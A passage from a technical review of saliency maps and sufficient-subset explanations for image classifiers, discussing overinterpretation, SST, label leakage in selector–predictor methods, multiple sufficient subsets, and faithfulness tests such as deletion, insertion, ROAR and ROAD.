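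The masking is suspect as well. A picture that is 95 per cent grey is unlike anything the networks saw in training, so their behaviour on it may be a poor guide to their behaviour on ordinary photographs. The selected pixels are those that produce a confident answer from one network in this setting, and they work poorly for other networks and for people. One ResNet18 classified the subsets with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained in the same way reached 25.8 per cent on them, and the two other types of network reached 29.2 and 27.5 per cent. The people's 19.2 per cent is much closer to these figures than to 94.8 per cent.

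Still, a better classifier would lose confidence when shown a few dots on grey. There is some evidence that the subsets also matter when the network sees a complete image. At every confidence threshold, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, although the networks' lower confidence in them should have made the subsets larger. When Carter, Jain and colleagues hid a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the subsets grew and ResNet20's accuracy on corrupted images rose from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.5 to 91.0 per cent.

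The explanation is literally accurate, since the pixels are sufficient for the prediction when everything else is grey. But it does not necessarily show what the network used in the original photograph. The network may have relied on the pizza there, even if it can also recognise the class from the plate. Overinterpretation is a real weakness of the networks, but the experiments do not establish how often it determines the prediction on an ordinary image.

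### Networks that output their own subsets

Bassan and colleagues try to remove both the slow search and the unfamiliar masked images by changing the training. In their method, sufficient subset training (SST), the network has a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for each input feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. The network then processes the image again with everything outside the subset altered. Training minimises

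L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises changes in the network's answer on the altered image, and the third penalises large subsets. Explaining a new image takes one pass through the network, about 0.0001 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 262 seconds for the 2018 backward selection.

In the main experiments, the hidden pixels could change by at most 0.12 in either direction, about an eighth of the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. They were not turned grey or black. The table gives the average size of the subset as a percentage of the image, then the percentage of images whose prediction stayed the same under such changes. Anchors is an older method that samples values for the hidden features, and gradient search is Fong and Vedaldi's earlier mask method.

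| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0 / 97.5 | 20.9 / 86.5 | 20.3 / 88.9 |
| Backward selection | 2.4 / 98.1 | 0.9 / 84.6 | 0.15 / 77.3 |
| Gradient search | 40.4 / 97.6 | 60.7 / 92.4 | 79.0 / 90.9 |
| SST | 1.4 / 99.3 | 13.0 / 90.4 | 0.46 / 80.9 |

On MNIST's handwritten digits, SST finds the smallest subsets, and they preserve the prediction most often. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, backward selection finds smaller subsets than SST, while gradient search finds larger ones that preserve the prediction more often. SST lowered accuracy by 1.96 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 per cent on ImageNet, and raised it by 0.15 per cent on MNIST. Training with SST takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

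The older methods explained ordinary networks, so the comparison is between different networks. SST may have produced better explanations, or it may have produced a network that is easier to explain. It cannot explain a classifier that is already in use without retraining it.

The test is also mild, because hidden pixels change by no more than 0.12 and the object stays largely visible. An ImageNet subset of 0.46 per cent is about 230 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, but the test doesn't show that the network can recognise the object from those pixels alone. A useful comparison would be an empty subset, whose survival rate measures only the network's resistance to changes of this size.

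In Bassan and colleagues' digit experiments, the results depended heavily on how the hidden pixels were treated. When these were turned black, SST needed 23.7 per cent of the image (about 186 pixels) instead of 1.4 per cent (about 11). The subsets from backward selection preserved the prediction for 98.1 per cent of digits when the hidden pixels changed slightly, but for only 46.1 per cent when they were black. Bassan and colleagues think that filling the hidden pixels with a fixed value makes the images too unlike ordinary ones.

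The size also depends on the settings. A larger ξ gives smaller subsets, but they preserve the prediction less often. In one experiment with ξ close to zero, the subsets stayed at about half the image. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the 0.5 cut-off and the random starting weights, which together select an arbitrary half of the pixels, and say that training then does little to change the selection.

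### When the subset gives away the answer

Some methods train a selector, which chooses the pixels, together with a predictor, which classifies the image from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that the selector can then pass the class to the predictor through its choice of pixels. If there are no more classes than pixels, one pixel is enough. The selector can keep the first pixel for a cat, the second for a dog and so on, and the predictor can use the pixel's position and ignore its colour. This subset is as sparse as possible and preserves every prediction, but it doesn't show what made the image look like a cat. Penalising the subset's size encourages this solution.

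SST trains the two outputs together, so it may be open to the same problem, and one of its results is hard to explain otherwise. When the hidden pixels of a digit took random values, subsets averaging 0.65 per cent of the image, about five pixels out of 784, preserved the prediction 99.1 per cent of the time. Five pixels among random ones can hardly show the shape of a digit, but they could serve as a code, for example if the network kept five black pixels from a different part of the background for each digit. With a black fill, such pixels would be indistinguishable from the hidden ones, which would help to explain why the subsets then had to be so much larger. A good first test of this conjecture would be to check where the five pixels lie for each digit.

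The choice of pixels can also hide part of the reasoning. Suppose a system keeps pixels from a hull if the background is water and from a wing if it is not. The choice between hull and wing indicates whether the background is water, so the system can leave the water out of the subset even though the decision depended on it. *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) extends this analysis to what it calls switch features, such as an input whose sign changes the probability of the outcome.

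*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) prevents both kinds of leak by selecting features in rounds. Each choice depends only on the values of features already selected and cannot be undone, so the selection cannot encode anything about the unselected parts. In the example, the system would have to select some of the water before the water could influence a later choice, so the water would appear in the final subset.

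## When is a scattered map the correct one?

If a network can recognise an otter from its face, it does not need the riverbank, so attribution there is an error and a map without it is more accurate. This is the strongest argument for concentrated maps because it concerns how the model works rather than what people find easy to read.

Experiments on photographs give it some support. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set into 49 patches. They looked for small groups of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a VGG network's confidence when all other patches were set to zero. For 80 per cent of the photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough, about a fifth of the image. They reasoned that if part of an image makes the network as confident as the whole, the rest may not add much to the decision.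 The other 20 per cent of photographs needed between 11 and 49 patches.

### One class against another

Shih and colleagues expect a sparser map to be more likely to be correct in a narrower case, when the map explains why a network chose one class over a similar one. Such a map should leave out whatever the two classes share. Apples and oranges are both round, for example, so the answer to "why an apple and not an orange?" should be the colour.

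GANMEX trains an image generator to turn the picture into a similar, realistic picture of the other class, and uses the result as the baseline. If the question is why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the generator keeps the left-hand curve, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The left-hand curve is then the same in the picture and the baseline, so it goes dark in the IG map and only the strokes that differ stay bright. Replacing a black baseline with this one raised IG's Gini index from 0.61 to 0.78 on house numbers and from 0.57 to 0.63 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 on handwritten digits.

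The digits show why the index is not enough to decide which map is right. With a black baseline, the gap inside the 0 where a 6 would have a stroke stays dark in the map, although that gap is part of why the digit is not a 6. The black-baseline map is almost as sparse as the GANMEX map, but partly because it leaves out such evidence, as Shih and colleagues suspected.

The sparsest maps did not score highest on every test either. On the digits, expected gradients produced less sparse maps (Gini index 0.83) than IG with any of the baselines, but it scored 0.41 on a faithfulness test that alters one pixel at a time, against 0.28 for IG with GANMEX. On a test that alters the 100 highest-ranked pixels cumulatively, IG with GANMEX scored higher, with 1.42 against 1.26.

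A correct map need not be small, even when it compares two similar classes. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs of apples and oranges. Maps made with GANMEX highlighted the whole fruit, while maps made with other baselines often highlighted only the edges, which suggests that the classifier relies on shape. If the classifier uses colour, as Shih and colleagues assume, the outline map is sparser but less faithful.

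### Two models with evidence everywhere

A simple model can use every pixel equally. Suppose a program estimates whether a photograph shows day or night from the average brightness of its 10,000 pixels:

f = Σ xᵢ / 10,000

Suppose a model outputs the mean of 10,000 pixels, so every pixel has a weight of 0.0001. For a white image, with every xᵢ equal to 1, the simple gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give each pixel 0.0001. The Gini index is 0, and the map is exact, because blacking out any 500 pixels lowers the output by 0.05, the sum of their attributions. Keeping only 500 of the attributions would make the map sparse, but it would also make the other 9,500 pixels look irrelevant, even though blacking them out lowers the output from 1 to 0.05.

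Real photographs vary in brightness, so their IG maps for this model would be uneven, with attribution spread over most of the image. A reader could easily mistake this for gradient noise, which also covers the image.

The second model also adds up its pixels, but stops counting once it has enough:

f = min(1, Σ xᵢ / 10)

A crude grass detector might add up the green values of all the pixels in a picture, divide the sum by 10, and cap the output at 1, so that enough green anywhere counts as grass. If an image has 100 pixels that all have the value 1, the sum divided by 10 is 10, and the cap reduces the output to 1.

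The simple gradient is 0 for every pixel, because a tiny change to any pixel leaves the sum far above the cap. For IG with a black baseline, every pixel has the value α at point α of the path, so the sum divided by 10 is 10α and reaches the cap at α = 0.1. Each pixel's derivative is 0.1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.01 over the path. Multiplying by the pixel's change of 1 gives an attribution of 0.01, and the 100 attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires.

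Keeping any ten pixels and removing the rest preserves the output of 1, while keeping only nine gives 0.9. There are 100! / (10! × 90!) ways to choose ten pixels from 100, so this image has about 1.7 × 10¹³ smallest sufficient subsets.

Other models can have even more sufficient subsets. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) consider a classifier that checks whether at least half the pixels are green. An all-green image with 100 pixels has about 10²⁹ smallest sufficient subsets. They prove that no classifier can have more minimal sufficient subsets for an image of that size.

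### Three questions about the same output

The maps of the capped sum look very different, but each is correct for a different question. The table compares them with the maps of an average over the same 100 pixels, f = Σ xᵢ / 100.

| Question | Method | Average | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the pixels share the output? | IG, black baseline | 0.01 each | 0.01 each |
| What small change would alter it? | Simple gradient | A change to any pixel | None |
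| What would be enough to keep it? | Smallest sufficient subset | All 100 pixels | Any ten pixels |

For the capped sum, IG gives a flat map with a Gini index of 0. The simple gradient gives a blank map, whose index is undefined. A map of one sufficient subset has ten bright pixels and an index of 0.9. All three are faithful if the reader knows what each one measures.

People misread these maps when they take the answer to one question as the answer to another. The pixels are relevant even though the first map is blank, since blacking out all of them lowers the output to 0. The flat map doesn't show whether the model needs every pixel, because IG gives the same map for the average, which does need every pixel, and for the capped sum, whose output stays the same when any 90 are removed.

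The ten-pixel map misleads a reader who takes the other 90 pixels to be unimportant. By that reasoning, every pixel is unimportant, because each one is left out of some sufficient subset. This is the weak step in the argument for concentration, because even when part of an image is enough, the rest may be enough too.

The choice of the ten pixels is also arbitrary, and may depend only on how the search breaks ties. Averaging the maps of all the smallest subsets removes this dependence. Each pixel belongs to a tenth of these trillions of subsets, so the average of their sparse maps is flat, with a value of 0.1 at every pixel.

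Chockler and colleagues use larger changes to rank pixels by their "responsibility", which is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of pixels that contains the pixel and causes the output. Bringing the capped sum below 1 requires blacking out 91 pixels, so each pixel has a responsibility of 1/91, or about 0.011, and this map is also flat. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* shows a photograph of a peacock in which responsibility peaks over one small area, but notes that this is not true in general, especially when an image has several sufficient subsets.

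In real networks, how much of a photograph an explanation covers also depends heavily on what the explanation is required to do. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* tested three networks on three sets of photographs. The pixels that its search tool, ReX, selected to keep the predicted class covered about 4 per cent of the image on average. They covered about 53 per cent when they also had to change the class if removed and give the network the same confidence as the full image.

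A ResNet-50 recognises a wash basin in one photograph with a confidence of 0.60. When shown only a very small set of the pixels, it still predicts the same class, but with a confidence of 0.04. A larger set, whose removal changes the class to "toilet seat", gives a confidence of 0.76 when shown alone. The tool had to add pixels to this set until 82 per cent of the image was visible before the confidence fell back to 0.60. The pixels outside the larger set therefore affect the output by lowering the confidence.

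The 53 per cent figure probably overstates how widely the evidence is spread. ReX adds pixels until the confidence matches the original to four decimal places. If the confidence is too high, it adds the pixels of lowest responsibility first, and it may need many of them to change the confidence.

A set of pixels that is sufficient for a class on its own may not be sufficient when more of the image is visible. In a photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels is enough for the class "ladybug" when every other pixel is black. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changes the class to "eft", a young newt, although the full photograph is again classified as "ladybug".

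Because of such differences, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) scores the brightest pixels in saliency maps separately for sufficiency and necessity.

### How often photographs have several sufficient subsets

The capped sum is an extreme case, but many photographs also have more than one sufficient subset. With their most thorough search, Shitole and colleagues found an average of 1.87 subsets per photograph if the subsets could not overlap, and 4.51 if two subsets could share one patch. They conclude that a single saliency map often gives an incomplete explanation of the network's decision.

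It is less clear how many photographs this affects, because two of the paper's tables contradict each other. In one, the most common number of non-overlapping subsets is two, but in the other, 79 per cent of photographs have only one.

Chockler and colleagues ran Shitole and colleagues' method and their own, MULTEX, on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Both methods searched for non-overlapping subsets of each image that kept at least 90 per cent of the original confidence. The older method found two or more subsets in 30 per cent of the photographs, and MULTEX found them in 48 per cent. When MULTEX only had to preserve the class, the figure rose to 92 per cent. The share of photographs with several sufficient subsets therefore depends heavily on what counts as "enough", and any search may miss some subsets.

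Alternative sufficient subsets can reveal faults that a reader would miss by seeing only one concentrated map. In a photograph that the ResNet-50 classified as a tennis racket, MULTEX found two sufficient subsets that included parts of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. A third showed part of the player's shorts and had a slightly higher confidence, 0.25.

Shitole and colleagues propose showing the alternatives together in a structured attention graph. The graph starts at the top with a few sufficient subsets of patches, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each subset branches into copies with one patch removed, each labelled with the network's confidence. The branches continue until the confidence falls below 40 per cent.

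In one example, a VGG network misclassified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence on the coast. With only the fence visible, its confidence was 52 per cent. Adding the fence's reflection raised it to more than 83 per cent, but the reflection was not enough by itself. A saliency map could highlight both the fence and the reflection, but not show that the reflection supported the label only together with the fence.

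### When the brightest pixels crowd together

Gradient maps can also concentrate on one part of an image when several parts matter. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, while studying small alterations to images that rearrange their saliency maps. In a photograph of a flower, the 1,000 pixels with the highest IG attributions lay in one small region. After an attack altered the image, only 14 per cent of those pixels were still among the top 1,000.

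The proposed remedy is to spread out the selected pixels. The method picks the pixel with the highest attribution, excludes its close neighbours, picks the highest of the remaining pixels, and so on until it has 1,000. It doesn't change the attributions. For the flower, the method raised the overlap between the pixels selected before and after the attack from 14 to 22 per cent.

Kamath and colleagues also relaxed the comparison by counting a pixel as a match if it lies close to a pixel in the other selection. With a tolerance of two pixels in each direction, spreading raised the overlap for the flower from 40 to 95 per cent. For a ResNet-50 on randomly altered ImageNet photographs, with a tolerance of three pixels, spreading raised the average overlap for IG from 71 to 84 per cent.

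Much of this improvement may come from the scoring. With a tolerance of three pixels, each selected pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. If the selected pixels are at least four pixels apart, 1,000 of them cover between about a third and nearly all of a 224 by 224 image. Two unrelated maps would often match by chance, so the scores need a baseline of randomly chosen pixels with the same minimum spacing.

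A stable map can also be unfaithful, and spreading out the selected pixels does not test what the network uses. Suppose a network relies entirely on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and the method must select 1,000 pixels. Even if the method excludes only the eight pixels around each selected one, it can choose at most 100 from the patch, and the other 900 must come from places that do not matter. This rule imposes scatter, just as the smoothness rule in some mask methods imposes compactness. A better test is to hide the supposedly important parts of the flower, separately and together, and record how the network's output changes.

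### Trained networks with spread evidence

Networks differ in how many parts of an image they combine. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched for sufficient subsets in 13 networks, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 49 patches. They blurred the patches outside each subset, then removed patches from the subsets one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

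If a network relies on many groups of patches, each patch adds a little to its confidence, and losing one does limited damage. Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour "compositional". A "disjunctive" network needs most of the patches in a subset, but it can use any of several subsets.

The table gives averages per photograph for some of the networks. Transformers are networks that combine information from different patches by comparing them with one another. Transformers trained with distillation also learned from the outputs of a convolutional network.

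| Network | Sufficient subsets | Patches per subset | Smaller groups keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, newer design) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S with distillation | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The main cause was normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network. Batch normalisation rescales each channel (the output of one filter) separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. When Jiang and colleagues switched from layer to batch normalisation, the number of smaller groups fell from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin. They suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction. They say it makes the network combine features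 less like a linear sum and more like logical ANDs and ORs.

Swin and ConvNeXt are therefore closer to the brightness model than ResNet-50 is, and a map that spreads attribution over several patches may describe them well. But Swin's evidence was still far from spread across the whole image, since its sufficient subsets contained only eight patches on average, or 16 per cent of the image.

The averages may also exaggerate the differences for a typical photograph. A subset of eight patches contains only 254 smaller groups, so nine such subsets could contribute at most about 2,300. The average of 7,268 must come largely from photographs with much bigger subsets, or from counting the same group repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues warn that the differences are overall trends, and that in many photographs all the networks use similar features.

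Attribution can also belong in the background. In one test of GANMEX, Shih and colleagues used pictures of a pizza or a stop sign pasted onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest. They trained a network to classify the four combinations separately, and it reached 96.6 per cent accuracy. A pizza in a bedroom and a pizza in a forest differ only in the background, so a map that explains the choice between them should highlight the background.

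To check this, they divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the part shared by the two classes by the average in the part that differs. A good map should have a ratio well below 1. When the object differed, IG's ratio was 0.71 with a black baseline and 0.46 with GANMEX. When the background differed, the ratios were 2.44 and 1.03. With a black baseline, IG therefore gave pixels in the shared object, on average, more than twice as much attribution as pixels in the differing background.

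## Can a map score well on a faithfulness test merely by being sparse?

Most claims that one saliency map is more faithful than another rest on pixel removal tests, which remove or restore pixels in the order a map ranks them. If sparse maps scored well on these tests regardless of what the model did, the tests could not show that concentration makes a map more faithful. On most of these tests, sparsity itself does not affect the score, but the location of the top-ranked pixels does. Sparse maps can more easily score well on tests that use the attributions' values, and on one such test an empty map beat nearly every real method.

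### Deletion and insertion

The two most common tests come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion test sets pixels to a constant value in steps, starting with those with the highest attribution, until the whole image is blank. After each step, it records the network's probability for the class it originally predicted. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of the image removed. If the map ranks the most important pixels highest, the probability drops early, so a low area is good. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

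If an image has four regions that contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to the probability, deleting them in that order lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.31. Deleting them in the opposite order gives an area of 0.69. Inserting the regions gives 0.69 if the largest contributor goes first and 0.31 if the order is reversed.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for the deletion and insertion tests because removing pixels can add misleading evidence. If the restored pixels form an oval on a plain canvas, the network may detect a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, and every method scored higher on insertion with it. Blurring works badly for deletion, though, because a good classifier can predict the contents of a small blurred spot from its surroundings.

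Insertion and deletion can favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion gives better scores to spread-out maps because they restore more of the secondary evidence early on. Its comparison of coarse and fine maps for one network suggests that deletion favours sharper ones. That would make sense, since hiding one decisive detail may be enough to ruin a prediction, while recovering the prediction from a blurred image can take more than that detail. A paper that reports only deletion scores may therefore make sharp maps look better than they would on both tests.

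### Only the order counts

The deletion and insertion metrics use a saliency map only to set the order in which pixels are removed or added, as Gomez and colleagues showed with their sharpened map of a bird.

A map of ten pixels, eight with attribution 1 and two with 6, has a Gini index of 0.4. Squaring the values gives eight pixels at 1 and two at 36, which raises the index to 0.7. Squaring keeps the pixels in the same order, including the tie among the eight weak ones, so both maps get the same deletion and insertion scores on any model. Adding 4 to every original value gives eight pixels at 5 and two at 10, which lowers the index to 0.13 and also leaves the scores unchanged.

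A researcher therefore cannot improve a removal score by exaggerating a map's contrast, and the test gives no evidence that the sparser version is more faithful. If one method beats another on deletion and also has a higher Gini index, the better score must come from how it orders the pixels.

Some methods now optimise this order directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a separate network to produce maps while the classifier stays fixed. For a randomly chosen k, they keep only the k highest-ranked pixels and adjust the map so that the classifier's output stays close to the original. Averaged over all values of k, this is the area under the insertion curve. They report that the maps do well on other measures too, which matters because a high insertion score is no longer independent evidence for a map trained to get one. (Their "deletion"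 removes the least important pixels first, unlike that of Petsiuk and colleagues, so the two scores are not comparable.)

Møller and colleagues also show that a perfect ranking exists only when the best set of pixels of each size contains the best set of the next smaller size. The earlier bicycle example breaks this condition. A patch of road is the best single region, with a score of 0.2, but the best pair is the wheels and the frame, which together score 0.8. No ranking can put the road first and the wheels and frame in the first two places. In such cases, the map with the best area under the curve is a compromise across sizes, and it may not show the best subset of any particular size.

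### Ties among zeros

Squaring a map's values keeps the pixels in the same order, but setting values below a cut-off to zero erases the order among those pixels. The test then needs a rule for ordering the tied pixels, and these ties may explain much of the loss in Gong and colleagues' sparsified maps. Møller and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule and note that methods that only pick out a set of important features are less suited to insertion and deletion tests.

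In the example with four regions, a cut-off that keeps only the strongest region leaves the other three tied. The same map's insertion area then stays at 0.69 if the tie-breaking rule happens to restore those three in the right order, but falls to 0.56 if it restores the weakest first.

On a real photograph, the tie-breaking rule may decide most of the curve, so a sparse map can gain or lose for reasons unrelated to the model. A map that keeps 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 image has about 2,500 ranked pixels and 47,700 tied ones. The ties hardly matter for deletion if the probability collapses within the first 5 per cent, but if it is still changing after that, the rule determines the rest of the score. A rule that starts with empty sky lowers the sparse map's score, but one that happens to restore a bird's whole head at once could easily beat the scattered order of a noisy gradient map.

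One easy remedy is to break ties at random, repeat the test and average the scores. Another is to stop comparing maps once the sparser one runs out of non-zero pixels. Some tests have a problem with dense maps instead. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) criticises a test of how well maps separate classes because its threshold relies on many pixels being zero, which is often not the case for maps of transformers.

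### Images the network has never seen

Removal tests, like the overinterpretation experiments, use masked photographs that are unlike the training data. When the probability falls, the map may have marked important pixels, or the drop may simply be due to the unfamiliar masking.

Gomez and colleagues looked for signs of this in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. They plotted its internal representations of 500 ordinary test images and of 100 images at different stages of the deletion and insertion tests. With 40 per cent of the image masked, the representations were already far from those of the ordinary images. Representations of blurred images were also displaced, but less. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so its distances are only a rough guide.

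Replacing pixels can severely reduce a network's accuracy even when the pixels are chosen at random. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixel values in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. Yet new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information was still there.

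Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, where small changes to pixels greatly alter the output, so they use coarse, smooth masks to make their own maps. These effects could help scattered maps on deletion tests. A few hundred black dots spread over a dog may change the network's output more than one black square of the same total area, even if the square hides something more important.

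*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows how much the fill matters. It tested explanations of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as healthy, benign or malignant, and removed patches in four ways. Two filled the patches with constant values far outside the range of real scans, one used the darkest value in the scan, and the last, attention masking, left the patches out of the transformer's calculations. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients and follows them from layer to layer. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations and gradients cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

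| Order of removal | Extreme dark fill | Scan's darkest value | Extreme bright fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Every method looks about as good as a random order under the extreme dark fill, presumably because filling the first few patches already ruins the prediction. Attention masking separates the methods from chance much better, and filling with the scan's darkest value works almost as well. Poolpol and colleagues say fixed fills in general bring the methods close to random, but their figures support this only for the extreme dark fill. They also say the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but the confidence intervals of the top two overlap under every fill.

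For the malignant scan shown in the study, Grad-CAM's map is more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods, yet it shares the best deletion score under attention masking and has the best insertion score, 0.637. So a map can do well on these tests without looking concentrated. The study used one network with 57 per cent accuracy and 116 test scans, which is enough for a counterexample but not for a general ranking.

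Attention masking works only for transformers. For other networks, researchers commonly use several fills as a precaution. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills. This makes a score less dependent on any single fill, but it cannot remove an error that all three cause.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new one on images altered in the same way. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they first compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour. They then train the new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A sharp fall in accuracy counts in the map's favour, because it means the removed pixels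 contained information that the rest of the image could not replace. They train five networks for every method and level of removal, since accuracy varies a little between training runs.

Researchers tested the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

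ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that if the new network's accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. That is reasonable, but the result is harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't drop. If a classifier recognises boats only by the water, a faithful map ranks the water first. Once the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the boats themselves, and its accuracy may hardly change. The faithful map then gets a bad score because the photographs contain a second clue that the original network ignored.

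Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant information and argue that testing several levels of removal will reveal it, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy is removed. This works if the map ranks all the copies highly. But if a map correctly leaves out the boat because the original network never used it, the test will remove the boat late or last.

Redundancy also affects scattered and compact maps differently. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network trained on images full of small holes can learn to fill them in. Hooker and colleagues suggest that these correlations are one reason accuracy stays at 63.53 per cent with only a tenth of the values left. Removing the same number of pixels as one solid block leaves the network no neighbours inside the block to copy from. A compact map should therefore have an advantage over a scattered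 one under ROAR, even if both have the same Gini index and contain equally important pixels.

### When the holes reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained to detect whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out and leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy does not fall and the good map gets a very low score. In the overinterpretation experiments, too, the network may have learned from the positions of the selected pixels.

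A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels a map had selected. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to IG, its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for complete images. Masks from a random ranking reveal nothing about the class, so comparing saliency maps with a random order under ROAR is biased against the maps. This weakens ROAR's finding that many methods do no better than chance.

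The remedy is to make the holes hard to see. The method of Rong and colleagues, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD has to solve the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness. ROAD does not retrain the network. A map does well if accuracy falls sharply when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, and stays high for as long as possible when the lowest-ranked are removed first.

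A sound test should rank methods similarly in both orders. With a fixed fill and retraining, the two rankings of eight methods were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01 (1 would mean identical rankings). SmoothGrad applied to IG, for instance, was the worst of four IG-based methods in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between results with and without it. Rong and colleagues therefore skip it, which cuts the computing time by about 99 per cent.

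Agreement between the two removal orders makes ROAD more trustworthy, but both could share a bias. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89, so the fill almost restores an isolated pixel, but it can only put a smooth patch in the middle of a large hole. If a map's top pixels are scattered, removing them first will barely alter the picture initially, and the map will look unfaithful. This probably favors compact maps even more than ROAR does. A fair comparison would include random maps with the same arrangement, such as random dots for a speckled map and randomly placed patches for a compact one.

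*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) objects that ROAD's fill works only for images, because other kinds of data have no neighbouring pixels to average. This limitation doesn't matter for saliency maps, since the data they explain are images.

### Comparing the top with the bottom

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces DiffROAR, which tests whether a map's top pixels are more useful than its bottom ones. ROAR does not show this directly, because it tests what remains after the top pixels are removed. DiffROAR trains one network on images that keep only the top k per cent of pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom k per cent, with all other pixels set to zero. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's.

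A positive score is good because it means that the pixels the map ranks highest are more useful than those it ranks lowest. For example, accuracies of 80 and 65 per cent give a score of 15 points. A negative score means the reverse. A random order scores about zero, and so does any map when k is 100, because both networks then see complete images.

Like other tests that use only the order of the pixels, DiffROAR does not depend on the Gini index. It shares ROAR's weakness of testing newly trained networks instead of the original, and because it replaces removed pixels with zeros, the positions of the kept pixels may again reveal the class. At k = 50, however, the top and bottom halves are complements, so their masks carry the same information about the class, and a difference in accuracy is harder to attribute to the masks' shape. At k = 10 the masks are not complements, and a compact top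 tenth may reveal much more than a bottom tenth scattered over the background.

### Tests that use the values

If the order of the attributions is not enough, a test can compare the size of each area's attribution with the size of that area's effect on the class score. Gomez and colleagues propose two such tests. Deletion correlation is the linear correlation between the attribution of each removed area and the resulting fall in the class score. Insertion correlation is the linear correlation between the attribution of each restored area and the resulting rise. A value near 1 is good for both.

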